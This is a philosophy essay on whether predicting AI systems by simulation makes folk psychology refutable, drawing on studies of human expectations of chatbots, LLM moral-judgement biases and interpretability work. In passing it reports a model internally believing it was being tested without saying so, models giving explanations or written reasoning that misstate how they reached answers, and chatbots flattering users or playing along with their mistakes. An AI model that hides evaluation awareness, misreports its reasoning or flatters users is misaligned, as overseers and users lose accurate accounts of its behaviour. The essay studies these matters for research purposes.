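People sometimes expect an AI system to act differently from a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player guessing game for money. Each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average won. A player who expects the others to reason this through should pick a low number. If everyone does so completely, they all pick 0.

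Students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who picked 0 was 4% against students and 15% against the chatbots. Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the chatbots, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize.

Both chatbots picked 50. The students who chose 0 had predicted badly but won anyway. The average of 50, 50 and 0 is 33.3, and two-thirds of that is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any number below 50 would have beaten these two models, so students could misjudge them and still win.

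These students seem to have relied on a belief about language models that led them to choose differently than they would have against people. This is hard to explain as a failure to set aside their own view. The change in the average is less certain than the change in picks of 0, because everyone played against people first and may have learned from that. Without the one session in which this version of the game came first, the difference in averages shrinks to 4 points and is no longer significant.

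The participants in He and colleagues' experiment played a similar guessing game but hardly corrected for differences between their own reasoning and the chatbot's. They guessed 51 themselves and predicted 49 for the chatbot, while GPT-4o picked 24. Expecting better reasoning from the model would have improved their predictions, but the same expectation misled Barak and Costa-Gomes's students about two older models. The two groups may have differed because Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited mostly students of quantitative subjects. The sixth of the students who had already reasoned well in other versions of the game made over a third of the picks of 0 against the chatbots.

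People also describe chatbots as different from people after talking to them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, discuss it with another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants judged the chatbots more rational than the human advisers but also more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and flatter. Participants could use such beliefs, whether or not they are right, to adjust for differences between themselves and a chatbot when predicting what it will do.

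### From one answer to the next

Besides predicting choices that depend on what someone wants, people have to judge which tasks an AI system can do, often after seeing it succeed or fail at another task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied this with 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. An August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. But it did about as well on problems that people found hard as on those they found easy.

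One group of participants predicted whether a randomly chosen person would solve a problem, and another predicted whether ChatGPT would. For each 10-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, participants lowered the predicted chance of success by 6.5 percentage points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. A problem's difficulty for people was almost unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it, so participants made only about half the correction needed for the target being a machine. A participant could have judged the difficulty by trying the problem herself, which would be a kind of simulation, or by using what she knew about which topics people find hard.

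What participants learned from a single answer also depended on how hard people found the problem. This makes sense for human targets. Suppose a good student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, a weak student solves 70% and 10%, and a given student is equally likely to be either. Failing an easy problem lowers the chance that the student is good from 50% to 14%, but failing a hard one lowers it only to 31%. Participants reasoned similarly about ChatGPT and lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem, although failing an easy problem was no stronger evidence of poor ability in this model than failing a hard one.

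Dreyfuss and Raux found the same habit outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some of its real mistakes. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. The others saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give, such as advice about baby food. In the first group, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% in the second. The strange mistakes made people less likely to choose the chatbot, even though parents mostly rated its answers as very useful.

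In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 of these responses, covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, they often relied on which abilities go together in humans. For example, some became more confident that an unnamed model could do basic arithmetic after seeing that it had answered an economics question correctly. When the researchers gave Llama 2 the same two questions, it answered only the economics question correctly.

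Vafa and colleagues also report that the more capable models did worse when mistakes were serious. The evidence is weak. Assuming users rely on a model only when they are 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 came last of eight models, but all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 came first.

In a small follow-up, people's expectations fitted human answers better than language models' answers. The participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which were which. The result therefore shows that people's usual way of generalizing suits human targets, but leaves open whether they would adjust if they knew the target was a machine.

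A similar problem affects tests of understanding. When a student explains a concept correctly, a teacher can usually assume the student understands it, because the teacher knows how students tend to go wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that tests written for people are valid for language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Its experiments found many cases in which models passed such tests but misunderstood the concept in ways people don't.

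People also seem to assume that an AI system has a general level of ability. The experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with what appeared to be one AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy differed between tasks. For every 10 points higher that people rated the system's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within each task, they changed their beliefs about half as much as the evidence justified.

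Biswas and colleagues think that rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at grammar may well be better than average at planning a trip, and carrying over a third of a belief from one task to the next is not obviously too much. Learning slowly within a task is more clearly a mistake, and it means that a wrong first guess about an AI system can last a long time, even when people see the results.

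Dreyfuss and Raux found that making an AI system seem less humanlike weakened the habit. In their experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI system, then learned whether the answer was right. People did better on the easy problems and the AI on the hard ones, so the best plan was to use the AI only for the hard ones. For half the participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. For the other half, it was a "black box". At the end, 73% of those with the black box chose the best plan, compared with 55% of those with the humanlike version.

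Changing only the wording of what people read about AI seems to do much less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed 815 responses from people who read articles about AI, most of them in versions with or without humanlike language. The wording had little or no effect on their views about questions such as who is responsible for harm or whether AI will replace doctors. But these readers only gave opinions, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux's participants made 60 decisions and saw the result of each. A neutral description may help people mainly when they can also see where the system succeeds and fails.

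## Which differences would a correction for language models have to cover?

To predict a chatbot better than most people did in these experiments, a predictor needs to know how the chatbot differs from her. It may lack information she has (an input difference), react more or less strongly than she would (a parameter difference), or reach its answers by a different process (an architectural difference). Researchers have documented all three in language models.

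### What the model has to go on

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that she is deep in debt. On Tuesday she starts a new conversation and asks it to divide 100 tokens between her and a stranger. A friend would remember the debt and give her more of the tokens. The chatbot can take the debt into account only if it has access to information from Monday's conversation.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates three things that people might call a model's memory. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They hold a compressed and imperfect record of the training data, and ordinary conversations don't change them. The second is the context, the text that the model works from when it answers, including the conversation so far and anything else the product adds. The third is the profiles, documents or old conversations that a product may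 store outside the model and partly insert into the context later. So the user's debt can affect Tuesday's answer only if the product saved that information and put it back into the context.

Users don't always realize this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes one who had forgotten an instruction from an earlier session and asked the model for a reminder. Another wanted to finish some code that "you and i were working on earlier", pasted it in, and objected when the model described it in general terms. The models did not always correct such users, and one seemed to go along with the mistake, asking whether the user would like to continue the conversation.

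The user would not discover the missing memory by imagining herself in the chatbot's position. She remembers Monday, so she will imagine remembering it unless she already knows that the chatbot can't. Once she knows, she can leave the debt out of her simulation, as she would for a stranger who skipped page two of the instructions. This may be enough to predict the tokens, but not what the chatbot will say if she mentions Monday. A person who didn't remember a conversation would usually say so. To expect a model to play along instead, she has to know something about how models respond when a user refers to something outside their context.

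### Answering "no" to both questions

One example of a parameter difference involves a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The person could be asked whether they would leave the meeting to help, or whether they would stay in the meeting rather than help. Both questions are about the same choice, so answering "no" to both is inconsistent. 404 Media described anyone who does so as thinking like a large language model.

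The example illustrates research by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they gave moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models recommended doing nothing more often than people did. They also answered "no" more often, even when "no" in one version of a dilemma meant the same as "yes" in another. They were more altruistic than people on problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

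People also tend to prefer inaction, so the models' stronger preference is a clear parameter difference. The models' habit of answering "no" is harder to classify. Rewording a question shifted people's answers a little, so the models' much greater sensitivity to wording looks like a difference in degree. But people had no general preference for "no", so the models may have been doing something people don't do at all.

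*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good. Some versions asked whether the model approved of an action and others asked whether it opposed the action, so supporting the same action required a "yes" in one version and a "no" in the other. A consistent model would support the action equally often in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, supported it 91 percentage points less often when support required a "yes" than when it required a "no".

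Part of this gap came from the order of the options. The gap was 91 points when "yes" was listed first, but Huang's figures imply that it shrank to 49 points when "no" was first. The average of the two, 70 points, is the model's bias towards the word "no". Half the difference between them, 21 points, is its bias towards whichever option came last.

GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of only 8 points and would have passed an ordinary test for this bias. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what. Without reasoning, Luna strongly preferred the affirmative answer, whatever its label (0.42, where the maximum is 1). A test with only "yes" and "no" can miss this preference, because a bias against the word "yes" can cancel a bias towards affirming.

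Even for one model, the predictor couldn't correct for the wording by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Huang describes the chance that a model supports a course as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*))

Here *θ* is how far the model leans towards the course, from −1 to 1, *m* is how much the wording shifts it, and *s* is how gradually its answers change as its leaning changes. The sign is plus when supporting the course takes a "yes" and minus when it takes a "no". Suppose *m* is −0.4 and *s* is 0.2. A model with no leaning (*θ* = 0) will support the course 12% of the time when that takes a "yes" and 88% when it takes a "no". A model that leans strongly towards the course (*θ* = 1) will support it 95% and 99.9% of the time. The predictor therefore needs to know both the model's leaning and its sensitivity to wording.

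She could not get either number by imagining the roommate's problem. She would understand that the two questions ask the same thing, decide to help, and answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. She could pretend to like the word "no", but nothing in the situation would suggest doing so, and it would be wrong for Luna.

A predictor may not need a correction for "yes" and "no" if she asks the model to state its decision in its own words. When Huang had models do this and used another model to classify their answers, the results agreed well with the models' ratings on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87). The predictor would still need a correction for any difference in the model's moral leanings, such as a stronger preference for inaction.

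### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The best-known example of an architectural difference comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how it worked out 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. They found two routes running in parallel:

- A rough route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and put the sum near 92.
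- A precise route used only the last digits. The model had in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model then combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

To find these routes, the researchers built a stand-in for the model from parts that are easier to interpret, then checked their findings by altering the original model. The part that handled 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to supply the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as it should if the part supplies the last digit.

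They also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But when they traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic itself without that guidance.

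A predictor who adds the numbers herself will correctly expect 95. She may also expect the model to carry the 1, because she does, and the model's explanation will seem to confirm this. She is more likely to notice her mistake when the model gets a sum wrong. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85. If the rough route put the sum near 102 instead of 92, the model would answer 105, which is a strange mistake for someone using the school method.

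The model's method is partly familiar to people. Most have memorized the sums of one-digit numbers, and anyone can estimate a total and then work out its last digit. Once the predictor knows about the two routes, she can imitate them, just as she could allow for the man's face blindness once she knew about it. But she can't discover the routes by imagining that she is the model, because when she imagines doing a sum, she adds in her own way.

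She also cannot assume that other models add in this way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that language models process simple sums digit by digit, with separate circuits for different digit positions. It also describes a rival account in which models place numbers along a kind of spiral and add them by something like turning the hand of a clock, and another in which they mostly recognize patterns in symbols and do not really calculate. According to the paper, researchers still have no unified explanation of how language models do basic arithmetic.

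### When imagining might work anyway

Language models learn from human writing, and may resemble people closely enough for some simulations to succeed. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* notes growing evidence that models reproduce human biases, and attributes this partly to the human origin of their training data. People are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they have to push the victim themselves, and *A moral Turing test* found the same kind of effect in two early versions of GPT-3.5. A predictor could have expected this by imagining the two situations, without knowing anything about GPT-3.5. Lindsey and colleagues also traced some internal steps that resemble human reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, it internally represented the likely diagnosis, preeclampsia,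 and then suggested asking about another symptom of it, much as a doctor would. Later training may make models less like us. As Dolan reports, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found strong biases towards inaction and "no" in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version that had only learned to predict text. Most people use the chatbot versions, and a predictor can't use simulation to tell which human habits have survived the later training.

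### Rules of thumb and tests

Most users have only their own experience to draw on when they correct for differences between themselves and a chatbot. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews about chatbot memory. A substantial group of participants thought that memory lasts only as long as a single conversation. Some users therefore start a new conversation when the chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction. This works if the product carries nothing over, but otherwise the bad instruction may come back, along with personal details such as a debt the user mentioned earlier. Other participants thought of the chatbot's memory as part of its training data, and many admitted that they didn't understand it.

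The product's developer knows how the product fills the context, so it could correct this mistake by telling users what the product saves and when the product uses it. But somebody has to test the model to correct for "yes" and "no", since information about memory would not help there.

Behavioural tests don't require knowledge of how a model works, but their results can go out of date quickly. Huang found that the mixture of biases varied between models, with no steady improvement from older to newer ones, and concluded that no fixed discount could correct for them. Reasoning before answering also changed the mixture. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap by 70 points, but left Luna's small gap about the same while roughly halving its preference for affirming. Huang also documents behaviour changing while the model name stayed the same. A predictor therefore needs results for the version she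 is using, at the same reasoning setting, and preferably for questions like her own.

Testing what a model does also doesn't show how it does it. If a model answered thousands of two-digit sums without error, it could be using either the school method or the parallel routes. The predictor could still rely on those results for more two-digit sums, but she would have less reason to trust them for long sums, where the two methods might fail in different places.

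### Asking the model, or looking inside it

The correction would be much easier to make if models could tell us how they work. The addition example shows the danger of relying on what they tell us, but it comes from one old model, and later studies have found less clear-cut results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can report their internal states accurately, but not consistently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. When researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, for instance, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' judgements did. Models given a hint also tended to use it, but mentioned it in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

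Researchers have also tried to train models to describe themselves better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to explain its internal workings more accurately than another model can. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), several studies have found such an advantage, but it is not evidence of introspection, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model first has to translate them. A predictor can use an accurate description whether or not it came from introspection, but she usually can't tell which descriptions are accurate without other evidence.

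That evidence could come from studying the model's internals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which it believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A predictor could easily miss this input difference. If she mistook the test for a real emergency and imagined what she would do, she would start from the wrong belief about the situation, and she couldn't detect the error from the model's answer.

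Such methods still explain only part of what models do. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues said that their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their best examples captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but this has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

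One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Most users can see only the reasoning a model writes down, which was never a fully reliable guide and may now leave out more.

Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that we can now understand most of the individual neurons in language models, even very large ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models given extra training. But a predictor could know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the billions of connections between neurons will produce. For now, a predictor who wants to know how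 many of the 100 tokens a model will give away would learn more by giving it similar choices and counting the tokens.

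## Does predicting an AI system make folk psychology refutable again?

Someone who has watched a model divide 100 tokens a thousand times can predict its next gift from the tally. Most users have no tally, and the handiest model they have of a chatbot is their own mind. Simulation theory's defense against eliminativism was that people who use their own minds to predict others don't rely on a theory that could be false. When the target is an AI system, that defense may fail, for the following reasons:

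1. Simulation protects folk psychology from refutation only where the simulator relies on no claims about the target's mind.
2. A simulator can accurately predict a mind that differs from hers only by making corrections.
3. Corrections for architectural differences are claims about the target's mind.
4. AI systems differ from people in architecture.
5. So anyone who accurately predicts AI systems by simulation relies on claims that evidence could refute.

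Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole, though parts of it are familiar. For example, Heal and Goldman accept that simulating a radically different system requires a theory. The nearest published discussion is in Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He answers the objections that propositional attitudes are the wrong framework for explaining AI and that AI psychology may be quite unlike ours, but neither objection concerns simulation.

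The argument also does not establish eliminativism, because evidence could refute a claim about a chatbot without counting against folk psychology. No published author seems to have argued that the need for refutable claims about AI casts doubt on whether beliefs and desires exist in general.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is safe because it is a weak claim. It limits the cases in which simulation can protect folk psychology, without implying that simulation does protect it in those cases. Even if everyone predicted by pure simulation, their shared platitudes about the mind could still be false.

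Premise 2 is false as it stands. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by the school method will correctly predict that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95, although the model adds in a different way. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that we can also predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals. A simulator could do this by pretending to want to help, which changes only her inputs. She needs to correct for a difference in architecture only when it affects the behaviour she is predicting.

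The argument is weakest at premise 3. Suppose tests show that a model gives 20 tokens more than people do, and the predictor adds 20 to whatever she would give. Her correction is a claim about gifts, which could be false but mentions no belief or desire. The same is true if she leaves Monday's conversation out of her simulation because the product doesn't put it in the model's context. "Chatbots want to please their users" is a claim of folk psychology, but it doesn't describe an architectural difference, since a flattering colleague could want to please people too. Corrections therefore tend either to describe how an AI system works or to use folk psychology, but not both.

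Shevlin gives a reason to expect this. Some everyday concepts of mental states are "deep", meaning that they partly concern the mechanism behind the state. For example, people with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, but they can still work out accurately how an object would look when rotated, though they take longer. We say that they do this without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery. Shevlin counts belief and desire as "shallow" concepts, which depend little on mechanism. If that is right, the discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two parallel routes has no bearing on whether it believes that 36 and 59 make 95.

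Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought common sense requires more of a belief than this, namely that it be a separate state that can cause something on its own. Premise 3 supports eliminativism only if they were right.

Premise 4 is true, but how much it matters depends on the level at which we compare people with models. The cognitive scientist David Marr distinguished what an information-processing system does, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Language models have no brain cells, and at least one adds by an unfamiliar procedure, but people and models may still do much the same thing when asked for a sum.

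With these repairs, the argument supports a weaker conclusion. When a difference in architecture changes what an AI system does, a simulator can predict that behavior reliably only with information that could be false. That information may or may not belong to folk psychology.

### If the claims are only about AI

Suppose people do use folk psychology, and predict chatbots by assuming that chatbots want to please their users. If these predictions keep failing, that still doesn't seem to be evidence that humans lack desires, because the assumption was only about chatbots.

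But the assumption used the word "want". If one claim about what chatbots want fails, we can try another. If all such claims fail while claims that don't mention wants succeed, we have reason to stop applying the word to chatbots. This would be selective eliminativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, anyone who denies that some type of thing exists is an eliminativist about that type, as Hume arguably was about the self. Someone can likewise deny that AI systems have beliefs and desires while accepting that people do.

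Failure to predict AI systems could count against folk psychology as a theory of people if it contained laws about everything that talks sensibly. One such law might be that speakers who announce a plan usually intend to carry it out. Shevlin recounts how Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, and the model announced that it would deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Enough cases like this would refute a law about all speakers, but people could restrict the law to human beings and go on using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich argued in 1983 that folk psychology is unfit for "exotic subjects" such as animals and very young children. On that view, failure with chatbots would only confirm that the theory applies to a narrow range of subjects.

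If failed predictions would be evidence against an AI system having beliefs, successful ones should be evidence for it. Jerry Fodor argued that folk psychology predicts people's behaviour so well that beliefs and desires must be real, and Shevlin notes that the same reasoning could extend to language models. So it matters how well we can predict a model's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

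Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether patients should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They were asked sixteen separate questions about each case. One required a probability, two required a judgement on a five-point scale, and thirteen required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

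If a model acts on a belief about a patient, a single number *z*, its degree of belief that the patient has the disease, should account for all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of a "yes" to each decision rises with *z*:

chance of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*α* + *β* · ln(*z* ÷ (1 − *z*)))))

*β* measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and *α* helps set the point at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. Suppose *β* is 2 and *α* is 1.39. The model will then answer yes 20% of the time when its degree of belief is 0.2, 50% of the time when it is 1/3, and 80% of the time when it is 0.5.

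Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one per case made no detectable difference. For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate for an area, or a way of framing the decision, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

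An eliminativist about AI might have expected this test to fail, so the result counts against them. But it tells us more about belief than desire. In twelve of the thirteen decisions, the prompt supplied a probability threshold, stakes or costs, so the experiment shows little about what a model wants when nobody tells it what to aim for, which is what someone predicting a gift of tokens needs to know. A very simple program that calculated a probability and compared it with a threshold would also pass. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

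### When people make no correction

Perhaps ordinary users have no theory of AI to refute. He and colleagues found that participants projected their own choices onto a chatbot about as much as onto other people, although they predicted people far more accurately. If participants simulated the chatbot without correction, they used no information about how chatbots differ from them.

This doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion, which is only about people who predict AI systems accurately. If a predictor assumes that the chatbot is like her, a bad prediction may refute that assumption. But, as in the reply to Jackson, someone who simply projects needn't assume any likeness, so her failed prediction may show only that her method works badly on chatbots.

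If she expected 30 tokens and learns that the chatbot gave 49, she can keep predicting 30 only by supposing that the first result was a fluke or that the chatbot is like her after all. Evidence could refute either supposition, but neither refers to beliefs or desires, so refuting them wouldn't support eliminativism.

### What is left of "precisely"?

People also need theory to correct for differences among themselves, as with the stranger's debt and the man's face blindness, and they don't always need it to predict an AI system, as the sum of 36 and 59 shows. So it is wrong to say that theory returns precisely for AI.

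Many doubts about AI beliefs are also doubts about beliefs in general. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) describes a talk about language models' medical decisions. A listener objected to the word "beliefs", and the speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

The remaining difference is mostly in how much of her own mind a predictor can use without correction. She can usually trust most of it when predicting another person, correcting for a few things, but with a chatbot she doesn't know in advance which parts she can trust. Her arithmetic gives her the right answer, her memory of Monday misleads her, and her generosity may lead her to guess too high or too low, depending on the model.

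One difference between simulating a stranger and simulating a chatbot looks less like a matter of degree, because someone simulating a stranger knows who the target is, while someone simulating a chatbot may have to decide whether the target is the model, one conversation with it or a character it is playing. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, and asked for a probability several times after each one. On average, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between its lines of reasoning. If the model believes anything about who the werewolf is, it may believe different things in different conversations.

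*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points to a similar problem. Changing the context easily changes what a language model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a user writes about a miser with 100 tokens, the model may give its next answer as the miser.

People may also believe different things in different settings, so perhaps this is a matter of degree. But someone simulating Maxi doesn't have to choose among several thousand simultaneous instances of him, as someone simulating an AI system may have to.

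### Denying beliefs to AI only

A theorist could respond by ceasing to attribute beliefs to AI systems while still attributing them to humans. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, takes roughly this position. Lin argues that when we ask a chatbot to complete "Mao Zedong was", we are really requesting the words most likely to come next, given its training, and that the model, unlike a human, has no belief about Mao. Lin adds that a model trained only on English text would probably give a more negative answer than one trained only on simplified Chinese text, and that trivial changes of wording can change a model's answers.

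These observations don't separate models from people very well. What people think of Mao also depends on what they have read, and wording affects their answers. Some effects of wording on models are fading. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder examined closely, used nearly the same threshold for acting whether they presented a decision as a bet, a set of costs or a target probability. But Huang's results show that other changes of wording still sway recent models.

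Lin's main reason is that language models are statistical systems for predicting text. Shevlin replies to such arguments that a complete description of how a system works doesn't rule out a psychological description of it. If it did, a complete account of the brain would show that people have no beliefs. Someone who denies that AI has beliefs but accepts that people do needs a reason that doesn't also apply to people.

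Psychofunctionalism may supply one. On this view, we learn what a state has to do to count as a belief from scientific psychology rather than common sense. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that psychofunctionalists may deny that AI systems have beliefs and desires, because these systems differ so much from us internally. Chalmers objects that a definition tied to human psychology would also exclude Martians who seemed to have beliefs, and he thinks the word "belief" is less human-centred than that.

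*AI Wellbeing* draws nearly the opposite conclusion about language agents, AI systems that represent their information and plans in English sentences. If common-sense platitudes define belief instead, these agents would have beliefs and desires more or less by design, because their designers meant the sentences to work as the platitudes say beliefs and desires work. This also makes the agents a poor test of folk psychology, just as a clockwork model of the planets built to follow Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly wouldn't be evidence that Ptolemy was right.

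### Revising the concepts

Another option is to keep folk psychology for AI but change it. Chalmers agrees with Paul and Patricia Churchland that belief and desire are crude categories, and expects researchers to refine them. He proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Shevlin suggests letting belief come in degrees and vary along several dimensions. We could then attribute beliefs to language models while still distinguishing the models from people and simpler systems.

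A revised folk psychology could be wrong in many details, but perhaps not at its core. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to expect AI systems to obey some version of the principle that those who desire something do what they believe will bring it about, because this is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire. If so, no AI system could refute the principle, since a system that never acted this way would have no desires. Evidence would still help us decide which systems have desires.

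The revisions could also go too far. If we say that a stranger wants money, we expect them to keep more of their tokens, but also to look for extra work and to be pleased by a refund. If "want" carries none of these further expectations for a chatbot, the revised word is much less useful for prediction than the old one. At some point it would be more accurate to say that we had replaced the concept of desire, as eliminativists expect us to do.

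### Predicting first and asking later

Dennett's approach makes it less urgent to ask what an AI system has inside. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he treats folk psychology as an "intentional stance", a rough way of predicting many kinds of system, and regards beliefs as no more and no less real than centres of gravity. On this view, we should keep supposing that a chatbot wants to please its users as long as that lets us predict its answers. If it doesn't, we have learned that the stance is no use for this purpose, but we haven't refuted a theory about hidden states, because we never held one.

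According to a stricter version, interpretationism, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder quote this formulation from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, behaviour alone could refute a claim about an AI system's beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder's results would be direct evidence that the best models have beliefs about patients and werewolves.

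In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested thinking of chatbots as playing roles. We could then use folk psychology on them much as we use it on characters in a novel, without taking it literally. But Shevlin notes that when an actor plays an angry man, the actor's real intentions explain why the character shouts. If a chatbot has no intentions behind its performance, something else must explain why treating it as a character predicts its behavior so well. Its training on human writing may be enough, but Shevlin finds that more plausible for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, than for today's assistants, which keep a stable personality and can search the web or respond to new images.

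### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Chalmers would rather check claims about an AI system's attitudes against what happens inside it. He starts from David Lewis's 1974 problem of working out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system. Chalmers proposes to use them for "thought logging", which would list a system's propositional attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

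A log like this would make it easier to test the law that people do what they believe will get them what they want, because researchers would no longer have to infer desires from choices. Suppose a log showed that a chatbot wanted to keep its tokens, believed that it could, and had no competing desire. If it then gave them all away, the law would have failed for that chatbot. AI systems might allow a stricter test of folk psychology than people do. But if the law is part of what "desire" means, we would have to conclude that the log was inaccurate.

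Researchers are a long way from such a log. In work that Chalmers describes, researchers altered the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as it should if they had changed a belief. But it didn't complete the sentence "Rome has a tower called" with the name of the Eiffel Tower. These results give mixed support to the view that beliefs are separate states, each with its own effects. Chalmers adds that such methods deal with something like belief and don't obviously extend to goals, which matter most for predicting a gift. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' newer method, which translates a model's activity into words, may do better with goals, but someone would still have to check its translations against what the model does.

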